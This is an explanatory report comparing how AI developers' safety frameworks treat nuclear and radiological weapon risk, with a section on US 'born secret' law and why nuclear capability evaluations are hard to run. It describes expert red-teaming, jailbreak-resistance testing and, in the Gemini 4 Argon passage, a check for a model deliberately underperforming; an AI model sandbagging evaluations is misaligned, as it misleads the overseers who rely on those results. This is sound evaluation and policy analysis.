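| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | CBRN weapons: help for people with basic technical training |
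| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds help for moderately resourced state programmes |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Same two thresholds |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons only: one threshold for known weapons, one for new ones |
| 3.1 and 3.2 | 2 and 29 April 2026 | Unchanged |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Chemical and biological only; new definition for new weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Unchanged |

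Anthropic gave no reason in the policy for the omission. It had promised to record the differences between versions in the policy's log, but in the entry for 3.0 it only called the new version a "comprehensive rewrite" and referred readers to the announcement. There it gave three main reasons for the rewrite, none of them about nuclear weapons: its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments were moving slowly on AI safety, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone.

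Anthropic gave its reason in the February risk report, which it published with the new policy. In a footnote to the heading of the fourth chapter, the company says it used to write "CBRN" but has decided to focus on chemical and biological weapons "for the time being". It believes that knowledge can speed up the development of these weapons much more than that of radiological and nuclear weapons, for which access to materials is the bigger obstacle. It adds that it is working closely with the Department of Energy to make sure it models the risks from nuclear weapons adequately.

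Anthropic disclosed and explained the change, but in a place where few readers of the policy would look. The log should have included it, because it removed two of the four kinds of weapon from a public commitment.

The later revisions are consistent with the footnote. Since Version 3.3, a model reaches the threshold for new weapons if it can substitute for the human experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing them. Anthropic gives the example of a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates. In effect, the company has built its weapon thresholds around dangers that are limited by a shortage of expertise.

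### Is a shortage of material a good reason?

OpenAI argued mainly that it could not measure nuclear risk without classified information. Anthropic instead claimed in a footnote that AI adds less to a nuclear or radiological threat because knowledge is not the main thing the attacker lacks. The footnote does not mention secrecy or measurement. A good classified test would resolve OpenAI's objection but not Anthropic's.

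The argument is strong for the people CBRN-3 described but much weaker for the states in CBRN-4, because making fissile material is a difficult engineering problem, and a model that did some of the engineers' work could ease the constraint Anthropic relies on. The footnote does not discuss state programmes, so it does not explain why the company dropped the threshold that best fitted nuclear weapons.

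An appendix to the February report gives Anthropic's general criteria for prioritising threats, which make a somewhat better case. The company looks for threats that are both likely and potentially very damaging, and where AI clearly adds to the existing risk. It also checks scenarios against history, giving lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. It considers other factors too, including whether a threat would give early warning.

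Anthropic did not publish a nuclear assessment against these criteria, so this analysis is independent. For small groups, biology should rank above nuclear risk, partly because large nuclear facilities are easier to notice than a small biology laboratory. The ranking is less clear for states, because several governments have built nuclear weapons in secret, and early signs of these programs have not always been enough to stop them.

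Under the criteria, nuclear risk should have lower priority than biological risk, but a lower-priority risk can still have a threshold. In the same report, Anthropic judges that chemical weapons are less likely than biological weapons to cause a catastrophe of comparable size, because an attacker would probably need many smaller attacks, which would give the authorities chances to intervene. It says it is prioritising biological threats with pandemic potential for now, but it keeps chemical weapons in both thresholds. Nuclear weapons, which were included in 2025, could in principle have stayed too, even though biological tests reveal very little about them.

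### Weapons development as a kind of research

Version 3.0's threshold for automated research could still cover nuclear weapons. It applies to AI systems that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. Weapons development would naturally include nuclear weapons, and the threshold is not limited to amateurs or small groups.

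However, Anthropic tests only the last of these examples, AI research. It explains that AI research probably suits current systems best, could speed up every other threat, and is "more tractable to assess" than other fields. Anthropic leaves weapons research untested partly because it is harder to assess, a reason the nuclear footnote doesn't mention.

The reference to weapons has also become less important since February. In Version 3.0, the same list of fields also appeared in the definition of a "highly capable" model, which determines when Anthropic must have outside experts review a heavily redacted risk report. Anthropic wrote there that it hoped to develop measures for other fields over time. By Version 3.4, a model was "highly capable" only if it crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and the sentence about other fields was gone. Weapons development is now an example in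 one row of a table, with no test for it.

Anthropic has since said that it met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November 2026, when the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, in which it said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

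This finding is about AI research and provides no evidence either way about nuclear weapons. But it triggers a very broad recommendation from Anthropic, that a developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that no user or team, even one backed by a top-tier state, will become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the model or stealing it. It is hard to see how a developer could make that argument without considering nuclear weapons. However, Anthropic has not committed to meeting the recommendation unilaterally. Its own plans for this threshold consist of ambitious security research, central logs of AI development, checks on the models' behaviour, better internal red-teaming and risk reports with outside review, and they include no test for nuclear risk.

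### Nuclear risk in Anthropic's other documents

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is for the catastrophic risks that the company prioritises most, and Anthropic deals with legal requirements that "exceed or differ from" it in separate documents. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, while laws such as California's SB 53 define the term with specific thresholds. A nuclear danger can therefore fall within a legal definition even if Anthropic's policy contains no threshold for it. Anthropic covers such legal duties in its Frontier Compliance Framework, so readers cannot tell from the Responsible Scaling Policy alone whether the company has any obligation on nuclear risk.

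The risk reports of 2026 follow the policy. The February report has a chapter for each of the four thresholds, and its nuclear content is essentially the footnote and a line noting that the usage policy bans CBRN work. The August report runs to 186 pages. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside commentary, lists its three threat models as misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The introduction to the August report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), describes the company's changes to the policy since the previous report, including the new definition for new chemical and biological weapons.

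Anthropic's formal weapon assessments for recent models have the same scope. *Review of the CB risk determination* is an outside review of the assessment for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic already treats that model as able to give people with basic training significant help with known chemical or biological weapons, so the open question was whether it could replace or meaningfully speed up expert researchers. The reviewers urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, run more trials with human participants and commission independent risk assessments. These are the weapons Anthropic has tested most, so its private view of nuclear risk is even harder to judge from outside.

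Anthropic still appears to be working on nuclear risk. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* that the company advertised in July 2026 for an "Enforcement Analyst focused on Radiological & Nuclear Harms". Other posts covered chemicals and explosives, and financial fraud. The analysts' job is to keep Anthropic's AI from helping people cause such harm, and the company wanted candidates who could think like an attacker trying to get past its defences. An analyst might well stop a dangerous user, but enforcement deals with what people ask of a model after its release, whereas a threshold is supposed to make the company assess beforehand what the model could help them do.

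### How much of the 2025 contrast is left?

In April 2025, Anthropic's framework in principle required it to strengthen its safeguards or hold back a model if a nuclear evaluation produced a strong enough result. OpenAI had just dropped that requirement from its own framework. The difference was always larger on paper than in practice, because Anthropic's published evidence was biological and nobody outside the company could tell whether a nuclear result had ever influenced a decision.

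Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's main safety frameworks, leaving aside the documents they wrote for legal compliance, no result from testing a model for nuclear risk would now trigger stronger safeguards by itself. On paper, the two companies' positions have partly reversed. OpenAI's framework still has an entry for nuclear and radiological risk, though its promises are loose. Anthropic's policy has no such entry, and its promise to keep modelling the risk is in a footnote to a different document.

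Anthropic may still have an advantage over OpenAI in its longer record of testing with the NNSA, which the rewrite did not end. That testing could matter more than any wording if the people who decide on releases see the results and could change their decisions because of them. Anthropic has published nothing that would let an outsider check whether this happens.

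## How do Google DeepMind and other developers treat nuclear and radiological risk?

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI and Anthropic by widening the range of weapons its framework covers. The only weapons in its first framework, published in May 2024, were biological. In February 2025 it expanded that domain to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and it has kept all four under a shared threshold since. It has also tested Gemini models for radiological and nuclear risk and published some findings, though its benchmark scores and laboratory evidence come from biology and chemistry.

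### Why the category grew

Google DeepMind added a CBRN category to its framework in version 2.0, published on 4 February 2025, ten weeks before OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risk out of the group of risks it tests for. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 kept the category.

Google DeepMind gives only a general reason in these later versions, which is that early research led it to the domains where severe risks "may be most likely to arise from future models". It lists CBRN beside cyberattack, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research, but does not say what the research found about nuclear or radiological weapons. The change log in Version 3.1 describes that version's changes and gives only dates for earlier versions. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that September that the company was expanding its risk domains, but the domain it added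 was harmful manipulation.

Google DeepMind chooses which domains to track based on where it expects severe harm. Unlike OpenAI, it does not require a risk to be measurable before tracking it, so the secrecy of nuclear knowledge was not a reason to exclude nuclear weapons.

The law may help explain why Google DeepMind kept the category. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that the company, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, does not appear to have written a separate compliance document. If its framework serves both as its safety policy and as its compliance document, it has a reason to keep the grouping that regulators use. Google DeepMind has not said that this is why it kept the category.

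### What the CBRN threshold requires

A model reaches Google DeepMind's critical level for CBRN if it gives people with low to medium resources "uplift in reference scenarios resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". The reference scenarios are the attacks the company models in advance. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a model can increase it by making an attack more likely or more harmful.

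This wording affects nuclear weapons in particular, as some invented figures show. Suppose a model raised a small group's chance of building a nuclear weapon from one in a million to three in a million, and the explosion would kill 100,000 people. Expected deaths would rise by 0.2. If the model raised the chance of a radiological attack that would kill 50 people from 1% to 3%, expected deaths would rise by one. The nuclear case counts for less, although the explosion would be far worse, because the shortage of fissile material already keeps its probability low. Anthropic used that shortage as a reason to drop nuclear weapons from its thresholds. Google DeepMind's definition still covers them, but the shortage lowers the estimated harm.

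For its Gemini 3 Pro estimates, Google DeepMind drew on public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the estimates as highly uncertain because there is little historical data. The company used them mainly to decide which scenarios to prioritise.

Under Version 3.1, Google DeepMind can still release a model that reaches the critical level, but it must first develop safeguards, test how well they hold up and assess the remaining risk. It must also make a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the severe risk to an acceptable level, and an internal governance body must accept it. These steps apply to releases outside the company and do not restrict internal use or further development.

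The company also recommends a security level it calls 2+ for the model's weights. This level builds on a standard from the research organisation RAND, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states. Google DeepMind may accept weaker security if other developers protect similar models no better, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

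Google DeepMind justifies security level 2+ by arguing that the people who would gain most from CBRN help are unlikely to be among the more capable thieves. This argument fits biology better than nuclear weapons. It probably holds for a novice seeking a disease agent, but the users who could do most with nuclear help are governments, which are also the best-equipped thieves. The threshold leaves governments out because it concerns people with low to medium resources. Neither Version 3.0 nor Version 3.1 of the framework has an equivalent of Anthropic's former threshold for state programmes.

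In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, for CBRN attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". This could matter for radiological risk, since contaminating a city centre could well count as significant harm even if it might never count as severe. That is an inference, because Google DeepMind does not say what separates the two. The commentary on Version 3.1 makes the same complaint about CBRN as a whole, and adds that the company could better justify its choice of thresholds.

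### What the Gemini tests found

In 2025, Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with three public sets of multiple-choice questions, on virology, laboratory biology and knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. The last set covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity but not nuclear physics. The evidence on radiological and nuclear risk came from open-ended assessments, which according to the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) were led by specialists in biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. The AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of AI agents, quotes the company's conclusion that the model "generates detailed technical knowledge" in all three fields. The company did not consider the help consistent enough to matter.

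Google DeepMind published more about Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and the findings can be separated by weapon:

| Method | Biological and chemical | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice benchmarks | Scores on three outside sets | No scores | No scores |
| Open-ended questions | Accurate, with little new and too little detail | Same | Same |
| Expert red-teaming, compared with the web | Minimal uplift, mostly time saved | Minimal uplift, mostly time saved | Minimal uplift: accurate and actionable, but little beyond the web |
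| Outside testers | Time saved for trained users; minimal or negative value for others | "Moderate" potential for misuse | "Moderate" potential for misuse |
| Laboratory trial | Preliminary results with novices, biology only | None | None |

In the red-teaming, specialists worked through attack scenarios stage by stage and tried to get more from the model than they had found by searching the internet. In biology, chemistry and radiology, the answers lacked detail or got long procedures wrong. The nuclear answers were generally accurate and specific enough to act on, but Google DeepMind found they gave little uplift because they added little to what was already online.

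The nuclear finding therefore depends almost entirely on the baseline with which a model's answers are compared. Vague answers give little help whatever the baseline. If the answers are good but match public sources, the finding holds only as long as the model stays within public knowledge. Red-teamers can recognise published material by comparing answers with the web, but they may have more difficulty with an answer that goes further if the facts needed to check it are secret.

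The outside testers rated the model's radiological and nuclear misuse potential on a scale of minimal, moderate, significant and catastrophic. Google DeepMind does not name the testers, describe their tests beyond calling them a series of evaluations, or say which rating would have meant that the model had reached the threshold. It reports that the answers were not actionable or complete enough to provide significant uplift, and that this agreed with its internal results. The outside testers and Google DeepMind's own red-teamers both concluded that the model added little, but the red-teamers had found the nuclear answers generally actionable.

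Google DeepMind says more about how outsiders tested for chemical and biological risk. These testers ran scenarios with the model and found that it saved time for people with technical training, while people with less training got little from it and sometimes did worse. Google DeepMind also considered preliminary results from a randomised trial at Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices attempted physical laboratory work related to a biological threat using either the internet alone or the internet and language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. It included the trial because written tests are a poor guide to practical ability. The same doubt applies to engineering a nuclear device, for which nobody could run such a trial.

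### How far biology decides the verdict

Google DeepMind combines all of this evidence in one expert-led decision about a single CBRN threshold. In principle, results for any of the four kinds of weapon could decide it, so a model that gave enough help in a nuclear scenario would reach the threshold even if its biology scores were low.

In practice, biology has more ways to influence the decision, because the benchmark scores and laboratory trial let the company track biological ability from one model to the next. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, scored significantly higher on a laboratory biology benchmark than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, the previous best model, but showed no significant change on a test of solving problems in virology experiments. There are no published scores to compare for nuclear risk, so a reader cannot tell whether Gemini 3 Pro was closer to giving dangerous help than Gemini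 2.5 Pro had been.

Google DeepMind has also redefined the shared CBRN threshold. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off the alert that comes before the threshold. For a time the company could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold itself, but later analysis persuaded it that the model had not. Gemini 3 Pro scored better on biology but did not set off the alert, because Google DeepMind had by then adopted Version 3.0 and begun to assess expected real-world harm instead of mainly looking at ability in isolation. The company kept its safeguards in place as a precaution. The redefinition may be an improvement, but it means that alerts under different versions do not measure the same thing.

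By August 2026 the alert had returned. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that expert red-teamers got modest uplift compared with the web, though some drew out accurate, actionable information for every stage of "both tested scenarios". Google DeepMind still placed the model below the threshold, partly because the average red-teaming scores were modest and partly because experts had to steer it explicitly to get certain details.

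The card does not identify the weapons in its two scenarios, and two scenarios cannot cover four kinds of weapon separately. It refers readers to a longer report for details, but the card itself shows only that the model is below the threshold for "CBRN". The point about expert steering is reassuring where the feared user is a novice, but less so for nuclear weapons, because anyone with a realistic chance of making one would already have experts.

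In the card, Google DeepMind also ruled out that the model had reached the new lower threshold for significant harm, even though the model was close enough to the higher threshold for severe harm to set off its alert. This can happen if the company uses different scenarios for the two thresholds, but then a model could reach the higher one first. Radiological risk seems to fit most naturally under the lower threshold, so it would help to know whether any of that threshold's scenarios involves radioactive material.

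Google DeepMind kept the joint category for its strongest model, released in October. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers CBRN in one chapter, with threat modelling, assessments against both thresholds, outside testing and a check on whether the model was deliberately underperforming. In the chapter on safeguards, the tests of what the safeguards cover are headed "CBRN", but the tests of how well they withstand jailbreaks are headed "Chemical & Biological Harm". The company seems to have tested resistance to determined attackers most closely for chemical and biological weapons, the two kinds that Anthropic and OpenAI now put first.

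### What other developers do

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 was one source of OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a risk, and it has close counterparts to four of them. It has no separate criterion for measurability, the criterion that nuclear risk appears to have failed at OpenAI, though it does require a threat scenario that Meta can simulate. Even so, its thresholds cover only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and Meta left out nuclear weapons before OpenAI did.

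Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks in the same month, and both cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* rates a model's help with CBRN weapons on a four-step scale. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets one critical threshold, which a model reaches if it would allow someone without expertise to produce and use a CBRN weapon reliably. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues) describes how the company tested its most capable model for CBRN risk with automated benchmarks, expert red-teaming and uplift studies.

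xAI, the maker of Grok, began with refusals. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company describes safeguards meant to make the model decline requests that lower the barriers to CBRN or cyber weapons. Its risk policy of August 2025 accepts a model for release if it answers fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. That criterion measures refusals and leaves the model's underlying ability untested. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) adds an assessment of the model's abilities in CBRN, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation.

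The French developer Mistral was among the companies that promised in Seoul to write a framework, but METR's December 2025 survey includes none from the company. In China, the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* in July 2025, with tests of many leading models in seven risk areas. One area combines biological and chemical risks, and none covers nuclear or radiological weapons. China's national *AI Safety Governance Framework*, issued under the country's internet regulator, names nuclear weapons among the dangers of spreading knowledge through AI but sets no capability threshold for them.

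| Developer | Policy or test, with date | Nuclear and radiological risk named? | Threshold? | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 to April 2026 | Yes | Yes, shared CBRN thresholds | Yes, with separate findings for Gemini 3 Pro |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | Yes | Yes, shared CBRN scale | Policy calls for tests of the most capable models |
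| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, February 2025 | Yes | Yes, shared CBRN threshold | Nova Premier tested for CBRN as a group |
| xAI | Risk policy, August 2025; Grok 4.20 card, April 2026 | Yes | A limit on answers to restricted requests | Grok 4.20 assessed for CBRN as a group |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Not among its thresholds | No | "CBRNE" tests of Llama 4, without details |
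| Mistral | No policy in METR's survey, December 2025 | – | – | – |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Tests of July 2025 | Not among its seven risk areas | No | No; biological and chemical only |

### Naming a risk and measuring it

Meta reported tests of its Llama 4 models under the heading "CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive), but its description of the tests mentioned only the spread of chemical and biological weapons. The tests therefore apparently matched the scope of Meta's framework, which is narrower than the heading. The Future of Life Institute noted that Meta gave no details or numerical results.

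Naming a risk still seems to have some effect. Google DeepMind's threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the company had to form some view on each before it could say that Gemini 3 Pro was below the threshold. It hired outside testers for radiological and nuclear risk and published their rating. Anthropic has published nothing comparable, and neither has OpenAI since April 2025. A rating of "moderate" from unnamed testers is weak evidence, but it does show outsiders that someone tested for these risks.

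How much protection nuclear-risk evaluations offer depends on what the developer does after a bad result. Google DeepMind says it adds safeguards if it cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, much as Anthropic's 2025 policy required. Applied strictly to nuclear weapons, this rule would be demanding, because a company can check little about the classified steps. Google DeepMind appears to have avoided that difficulty by asking whether the model adds anything to what is already on the web. It can answer that question without classified information, but a negative answer is less informative about a model that can work out unpublished information for itself.

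Tests that focus on building a weapon can also miss part of the danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, summarises a year of preliminary work with nuclear security experts in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026). The Forum sees AI mainly as something that could speed up existing threats to nuclear facilities, for example by making attacks easier to plan. It also warns that new AI abilities may help people get past the physical and logistical barriers to stealing nuclear material or sabotaging a plant.

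Amazon's threshold concerns producing and using a weapon, so it does not clearly cover sabotage. Google DeepMind's definition is wider and includes help with developing, preparing or carrying out any CBRN "threat". Google DeepMind has not published a list of its test scenarios, so it is unclear whether they include sabotage.

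## Why does classified knowledge make nuclear capability hard to test?

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats detailed knowledge of how to build a nuclear weapon as secret, even when a private person works it out from public sources. An AI company that tests a model's nuclear ability therefore struggles to write realistic questions and cannot check the answers that matter most. It may also break the law by publishing what the model writes or storing it carelessly.

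### Information that is secret from the start

Most US government secrets become secret when an official decides to classify them. Information about nuclear weapons has followed a different rule since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a legal category for it called Restricted Data. According to *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the US secrecy system, the Act continued the strict controls of the wartime Manhattan Project. The 1954 Act kept the category, which the Department of Energy now administers.

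Restricted Data means "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of fissile material, or the use of that material to produce energy, except data that the government has formally removed from the category. The definition depends on the subject, so it covers information from a student's notebook as well as from a weapons laboratory. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified". *'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979) explains that the government has to show only that the information fits the definition and that the publisher had the state of mind the Act requires, not that anyone classified or leaked the information.

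Taken literally, the definition would make much of civilian nuclear engineering secret. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the regulation that applies the Act, narrows it by listing subjects that officials should presume to be secret or open.

| Subject | Presumed secret | Presumed open |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Detailed designs, including those of retired weapons; weak points of US weapons | General effects of nuclear explosions; date, place and approximate size of US tests |
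| Fissile material | Details of the critical steps in producing it | General descriptions of how production works |
| Reactors | Special features of military reactors | Civilian power reactors, but not enrichment technology |
| Science | Material properties useful mainly for weapon design | Basic physics, chemistry and engineering |

Officials then consider factors such as how widely known the information is, whether it would help a foreign state or a terrorist group, and whether the public would benefit from seeing it. If they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy, they may not classify it. Little of this concerns radiological weapons.

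To see Restricted Data, a person needs a government security clearance, a job that requires the information, and training in how to handle it. Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, anyone who passes it on in order to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. Anyone who passes it on with only "reason to believe" it will be used that way faces up to ten years.

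The regulation partly conflicts with the idea that private information is secret from birth. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information that a private person produced without a government contract. They must do so in writing and announce the decision publicly, but need not give details. Yet the same regulation presumes that new information fitting the definition of Restricted Data is Restricted Data until the department's classification director has ruled on it. It is unclear which provision governs something a private person has just worked out. The department could treat it as already secret, while the person could argue that it isn't because neither official has classified it in writing.

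### The Progressive case

In 1979 the government used the Act against *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, over an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had put the article together for the magazine from public sources and interviews with scientists and Department of Energy employees. In February the magazine sent the department a copy and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Officials replied that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. When the magazine decided to publish anyway, the government sued.

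The government argued that it could censor even public information if someone assembled it into something that threatened immediate and irreparable harm. The magazine replied that any diligent reader could find the facts, and that the First Amendment protected it from prior restraint, a ban imposed before publication.

In March, Judge Warren of the Western District of Wisconsin sided with the government in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) and barred publication while the case continued. He accepted that "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", but found that the article could help a medium-sized country develop one faster. He also reasoned that a wrong ruling against the magazine would do damage to press freedom that later courts could repair, whereas a wrong ruling against the government might contribute to a nuclear war.

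The judge found concepts in the article that he could not find anywhere in public, so he left open the government's theory that a collection of entirely public facts can be Restricted Data. But he gave weight to the skill Morland needed to recognise which information was relevant and make the right guesses. He mentioned the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a magazine photograph. A capable AI model might draw similar conclusions from published sources.

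In June the magazine asked Judge Warren of the Western District of Wisconsin to lift the ban, arguing that the information was already public. Two government reports containing the key concepts had been on open shelves at the Los Alamos library after officials declassified them by mistake, and newspapers had since published guesses. Warren refused. He held that the mistaken release had not put the reports in the public domain, and that the newspaper articles were too speculative to count as disclosure. On this reasoning, someone could copy a document from a public library and still be disclosing Restricted Data.

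Higher courts never reviewed these rulings. Other publications printed similar information that September and the government gave up its case, so the Seventh Circuit's decision, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), is a one-word dismissal issued on 1 October. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, says the magazine published the article in November and thinks Judge Warren's opinion still serves as a precedent. The precedent is weak, because a preliminary order from one trial court does not bind other courts. Nobody knows whether the Supreme Court would let the government suppress information that a private person, or a private company's model, had produced independently.

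### One nuclear test from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model could help government engineers in a country with a small nuclear industry finish a weapon. The company's staff are good physicists, but none has a security clearance.

The staff begin by writing questions, which should concentrate on the problems that delay weapon makers. They can get a general outline from published histories, but they cannot be sure which problems are hardest or which published accounts are wrong. Their questions will therefore tend to cover what is public. A former weapons scientist could tell them what they had missed, but that would risk disclosing Restricted Data. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data* makes it an offence for past and present government employees and contractors to knowingly pass such data to anyone not authorised to receive it.

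The company also needs to know the right answers. When two published accounts disagree, someone with access to the secret could say which is correct, but federal regulations forbid it. Under the rule in the eCFR, a person with access must not confirm or improve the accuracy of suspected Restricted Data in the open literature, because even a comment can do damage. For the same reason, the company cannot expect the Department of Energy to grade answers as an ordinary outside examiner would. When the *Progressive* asked the department to check an article's accuracy, the department responded with a classification decision.

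When a model answers a question about an unpublished step, staff without access to classified information can check the answer against basic physics and search the web for the same claims. They cannot tell a correct secret from a plausible mistake, so their grading is least reliable for the answers that would matter most to a weapon maker. Giving credit only for claims they can confirm in public sources would make a model that goes beyond those sources look weaker than it is, while giving credit for anything plausible would make a model that invents technical detail look dangerous.

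The company must then store the transcript. The regulation requires anyone who generates material that might contain Restricted Data, including computer files and emails, to protect it at the highest level it might need until an authorised person has reviewed it. Ordinary company servers would not be suitable because they make automatic backups and many employees can read the logs. The safest arrangement is to run the test inside a classified government computing environment, as US laboratories have done with some companies' models.

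Publishing a test score can also be a problem, because anyone who wants to publish material that might contain Restricted Data must first have the Department of Energy review it. A single overall score would probably reveal nothing about weapon design. Scores for each topic would be more useful to safety researchers, but a weapon maker would also learn from them which of the model's answers to trust. A company that ran a properly graded test might therefore publish only a general verdict, which readers would have to accept without evidence.

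### Why a biological test is easier to run

Virologists publish most of their methods, so a company can hire some to write questions and others to check the answers. Some biodefence work is classified, but no US law makes biological information secret from the moment someone discovers it. The Federation of American Scientists raised that possibility in the *Progressive* case, telling the court that recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different sources, might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish.

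Because of this openness, a consulting firm could grade the plans for acquiring a biological weapon in Anthropic's trial, and Panoplia Laboratories could watch novices attempt related practical work. Companies keep many of the questions and answers from these tests private, but they choose what to withhold and can share it with outside testers under contract.

Tests of open knowledge can also be flawed, as the biological tests that OpenAI retired show. But OpenAI's staff could find those flaws because they could examine the answers and ask other specialists. A badly written nuclear question about a classified step could stay in use for years without anyone at the company noticing.

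### When a model gets a secret right

A model could produce Restricted Data by repeating a document that an official had released by mistake, or by combining public facts into something secret. Two Princeton researchers, Zhang and Henderson, argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the Act may well apply to both. They think a developer would very probably be liable if its model gave out secret nuclear information, even if the model had put it together from public sources. In their view, if users reach the model through a company's servers and the company can filter its answers, perhaps only the outputs are secret. But if anyone can download the weights and the secret can be extracted from them, the weights themselves may be Restricted Data, and the developer cannot take them back.

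Zhang and Henderson are probably too confident about liability, because a developer would rarely intend to help a foreign power, so the case would depend on what the developer had reason to believe. They suggest that a company's public warnings about CBRN risk could count against it, and that Judge Warren inferred the magazine's state of mind largely from how harmful the article could be. However, before the suit, officials had told the magazine's editors that the article contained Restricted Data and that publishing it would help other countries. A developer with no such warning would be in a stronger position.

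This gives companies a reason not to test. A company that tests its model, finds an alarming answer and releases the model anyway has more reason to believe that harm will follow than a company that never looked. The rule for government contractors may add to the problem, since it covers any contractor that knowingly passes on data it has reason to believe is Restricted Data, whatever the contractor believes about harm. Many AI companies sell their models to federal agencies and might fall under this rule, although it is uncertain how a court would apply it to text that a model generates for a customer.

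The regulation gives only rough guidance on handling such an answer. Staff should limit access to it, protect it as if it were classified, ask the department for a review through a secure channel, and publish nothing in the meantime. A company that already works with the department can do this fairly easily. Others can write to its Office of Classification, which aims to answer questions about its procedures within 60 days, a long time to delay a release. Deleting the transcript would not solve the problem, because the model could give the same answer to someone else. The company would have to block such answers without knowing exactly which part was correct.

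The rules on managing Restricted Data contained nothing specific to AI in August 2026. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds for when a model raises questions under the Act, and to tell developers how to test for them. They also question whether controlling information is still the right approach. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information. According to Zhang and Henderson, the government then classified his work. They suggest that if a chatbot could produce such a design for anyone, governments might do better to concentrate on later steps towards a weapon.

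*Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal analysis of how the government could constrain dangerous AI, treats the Atomic Energy Act as an administrative precedent for classifying AI research itself. Such a law would face the objection to prior restraint that the magazine *The Progressive* raised, which the courts have not settled.

### What companies can test without secrets

A company without access to classified information can still learn something from public question sets. *NuclearQA* (Acharya, Munikoti and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at the Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, contains 100 questions that experts wrote to test real understanding of nuclear subjects. Even the best models of the time did poorly, but models have improved so much since then that the result is a poor guide to current ones. Such a set measures only background knowledge, which many nuclear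 engineers also have, and the published questions may end up in models' training data.

Some public tests with "nuclear" in their names don't measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave models 151 scenarios about escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The models' choices varied with the subject and, in a crisis, with the country they were advising. These results are useful to a government that might take a model's advice.

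Refusal tests avoid the problem of secret answers, because a grader doesn't need to know the correct answer to see that a model refused. They can also show whether a model refuses harmless questions from students and reactor engineers. But they cannot replace tests of what the model can do without its restrictions.

Experts can learn more by questioning an unrestricted model at length, as OpenAI's contractors and Google DeepMind's red-teamers did. If an answer goes beyond public sources, they may not be able to tell whether it is right, but a company could still treat it as a reason to call in the government. This seems a better use of uncleared experts than asking them to judge the whole risk.

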